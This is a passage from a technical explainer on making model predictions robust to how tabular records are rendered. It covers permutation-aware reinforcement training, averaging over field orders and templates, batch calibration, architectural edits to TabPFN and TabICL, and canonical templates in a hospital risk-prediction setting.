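$$\hat{A} = 0.1\,\hat{A}^{(1)} + 0.9\,\hat{A}^{(2)}$$

to decide which answers to make more likely. Suppose the model is right all five times with one column order and wrong all 15 times with the other three. Within each order every answer earned the same reward, so the first comparison teaches the model nothing. In the second, each correct answer is 1.7 standard deviations above the average and each wrong one is 0.6 below it.

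After training on 50 classification datasets, TabXLLM averaged 84.4% on their test records, about the same as TabPFN's 84.1%. Cai and colleagues also tested simpler versions of the method, with 20 answers per record in each:

| Version | Accuracy compared with the full method (points) |
|---|---|
| One random column order per record | −7.8 |
| Four orders, compared only within each order | −5.2 |
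| Four orders, compared only across all 20 answers | −4.7 |

Using four orders per record gained about 3 points over plain shuffling, and combining the two comparisons gained about 5 more. Shuffling alone explains little of the method's advantage.

These figures measure accuracy, so they don't show whether the answers became less dependent on column order. Rewarding correct answers equally in every order doesn't force the model to ignore the order. Unless the model is always right, it can earn the same total reward in two column orders while failing on different records in each.

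Cai and colleagues prove that the expected reward is the same for two column orders. But the proof assumes that the model already gives the same distribution of answers for both, so it doesn't show whether column order affects the answers.

### Averaging over renderings

Without any retraining, a developer can run the model on several renderings of a record and average the predictions. For field order, averaging can give exact invariance. If a record x has d fields and s<sub>π</sub> writes them in order π, the average over all orders is

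$$\bar f(x) = \frac{1}{d!}\sum_{\pi} f(s_\pi(x)).$$

With two fields, this is the average of the prediction with age first and the prediction with blood pressure first. Swapping the fields in the original record only swaps the two terms, so the average stays the same. The same is true for any number of fields, because rearranging the record only changes the order in which the predictions are added.

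Averaging predictions over every field order is impractical for most records because it takes too many predictions. Ten fields have 10! = 3,628,800 orders, which would take 42 days at one prediction per second. The usual substitute is to average over a random sample of K orders, which takes K times as much compute as a single prediction. If predictions for a patient have a standard deviation of σ across orders, the sample average has a standard deviation of σ/√K. When σ is 6 percentage points, the average has a standard deviation of 3 points with four orders and 1 point with 36. A different sample can still change the decision for patients very close to a cutoff.

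Averaging works for templates too. In the crossed test of the two hospitals, averaging over both templates gives a predicted risk of 17% for hospital A's patients and 8% for hospital B's. This shrinks the gap between the hospitals from 15 points to 9, and the remaining 9 points come from differences between the patients. The model still relies on the template, but every patient now gets the same mixture of templates. Averaging doesn't remove cues that appear in both templates, such as an empty lactate field.

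Averaging a model's predicted probabilities over several renderings of a record can be worse than using the best single rendering, but the log loss of the average is never higher than the average log loss of the separate renderings. Averaging may also make a model's confidence more realistic. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), a study of models that control robots, found that the gap between confidence and actual success generally narrowed as researchers averaged over more wordings of an instruction.

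### Comparing the remedies

Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025), in *When Punctuation Matters*, compared several remedies on 52 tasks and eight open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. For each task, they measured the gap between the best and worst accuracy over ten formats, which differed in features such as punctuation, spacing and capital letters. They checked whether each remedy narrowed this gap compared with a prompt containing two solved examples.

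| Remedy | Models with a significantly smaller gap | Effect on accuracy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch calibration | 6 of 8 | Higher | Almost none |
| Averaging over formats | 4 of 8 | Lower | One run per format |
| Fine-tuning on varied formats | 1 of 8 | Much higher | Labelled data and training |

Batch calibration averages the scores for each answer over a batch of records, then subtracts that average from each record's score for that answer. If switching to Markdown raises every "Yes" score by the same amount, the average rises equally and the subtraction cancels the increase.

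Averaging across formats reduced accuracy because one bad format could worsen the combined result. Fine-tuning on varied formats barely changed sensitivity to format, and in one model the gap between formats grew. Adding a penalty for disagreement between formats gave worse results than fine-tuning without it. These results suggest that varied training data may not be enough, though the fine-tuning changed only a small set of added weights.

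Batch calibration depends on the outcomes being fairly balanced. When Seleznyov and colleagues made one answer correct for 90% of the examples, its performance fell more than that of any other method. Batch calibration pushes predictions towards an even split, so in a hospital where few patients die, it would tend to predict too many deaths.

Subtracting one average from all the scores in a mixed batch also can't remove the effect of the two hospitals' shortcut, because the template raises the scores of some records and not others. Calibrating each hospital separately would remove it, but would also erase the real difference between their patients from the scores.

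Choosing the option to which the model assigns the highest probability gave more stable results across formats than letting the model write its answer. For Gemma 2 9B, it also raised average accuracy from 55% to 66%. Part of this improvement may come from the scoring, which required written answers to match exactly. The method needs access to the model's probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide.

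### Changing the model's design

A model that ignores order by design doesn't need averaging. Even models built for tables don't fully achieve this. TabPFN, for example, is still sensitive to column order. Biloš and colleagues traced this sensitivity to particular components and tried removing them.

- TabPFNv2 puts columns into pairs and gives each pair a positional signal. After the researchers set the weights behind this signal to zero, the model ignored the order of the pairs and the order within each pair, with no loss of accuracy. A shuffle that creates new pairs can still change its predictions.
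- TabICLv2 marks column positions with rotary encodings, which turn a column's internal representation by an angle that depends on its place. Without them, the model ignores circular shifts, such as moving the last column to the front, and its accuracy hardly changes. It also groups nearby columns, so other shuffles can still matter.
- TabICLv1 without rotary encodings ignores column order completely, but loses about 15 percentage points of accuracy.
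- Mitra has no positional components and is about as accurate as the other two current models.

The paper's discussion calls the first two edits "exact column invariance", but its detailed results support only these narrower claims.

TabICLv1's loss shows that column positions can be useful. Its accuracy fell by 44 points on a dataset about balancing a scale, where the columns give the weight and distance on each side and all contain the same range of numbers. A model has to tell these columns apart to work out which way the scale tips. When the researchers trained TabICLv1 from scratch without rotary encodings, average accuracy over many datasets fell by only 0.8 points. Making it ignore the order of the class labels as well brought the loss to 2.6 points.

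Serialized records largely avoid this difficulty because a field such as "left_weight: 3" identifies its column wherever it appears. But to make an ordinary language model ignore field order, developers would have to change its positional encodings and causal mask, and probably retrain it. Even then, the model could be sensitive to brackets, placeholders and wording.

Evidence is mixed on whether training can replace a design that ignores column order. *Robust Detection of Synthetic Tabular Data under Schema Variability* (2025) compares two models for detecting synthetic tables. Shuffling the columns during training didn't significantly improve the model that reads a table as ordinary text, and that model still performed worse than the one designed to ignore column order. The CASE system of Schindler and colleagues has no such design, but its average rank among competing methods varied by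 only about 0.1 across five column orders.

### One canonical rendering

Canonical rendering, which means writing every record in one fixed format, takes the least computation of any way to get stable answers because it needs no extra model runs. Software converts each incoming record to the same template, field order, units and marker for missing values. Two equivalent inputs then become the same text, so the model's answers can differ only through its own randomness.

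Rendering every record in one canonical template hides a model's dependence on format without removing it. If the hospitals adopt template A for everyone after the model has learned to associate it with higher risk, the average predicted risk for hospital B's patients in the crossed test rises from 5% to 11%. The shortcut still distorts the predictions, but a comparison of incoming formats would find no instability because every record now looks the same.

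If the hospitals adopt the template before training, it can't become a shortcut, because it is the same for every patient. The model may still depend on it, as agents trained on one prompt wording did, and do badly if the template changes. It seems sensible to train on varied renderings and then use a single one in practice. MoMaTune's best prediction scores came from a similar sequence, with shuffled fields first and a fixed order afterwards.

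A hospital should also keep the template under version control and store the version number with each prediction. Staff can then treat a new heading or placeholder as a change to the whole prediction system and rerun their test records before releasing the new template.

The prompt can include a schema that lists every field, its unit, its permitted values and the meaning of a blank. If the schema lists lactate and the record has no lactate line, the prompt at least shows that a value is missing. In the TabLens experiments, column names and a task description together improved predictions far more than the choice of layout did. But a schema lengthens the prompt, and its own layout also needs testing.

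For exact lookup, code or a database query is usually better than asking the model to find a value in a long text. In the earlier tests of tool replies, most models did better when they wrote code to read the JSON. Code also depends on format, since a query fails when somebody renames a column, but that failure often produces an error message. Replacing the model with code is harder for predictions. A query can fetch a patient's latest creatinine result exactly, but the software then has to write the result out as text, and the model still has to weigh it against everything else in the chart.
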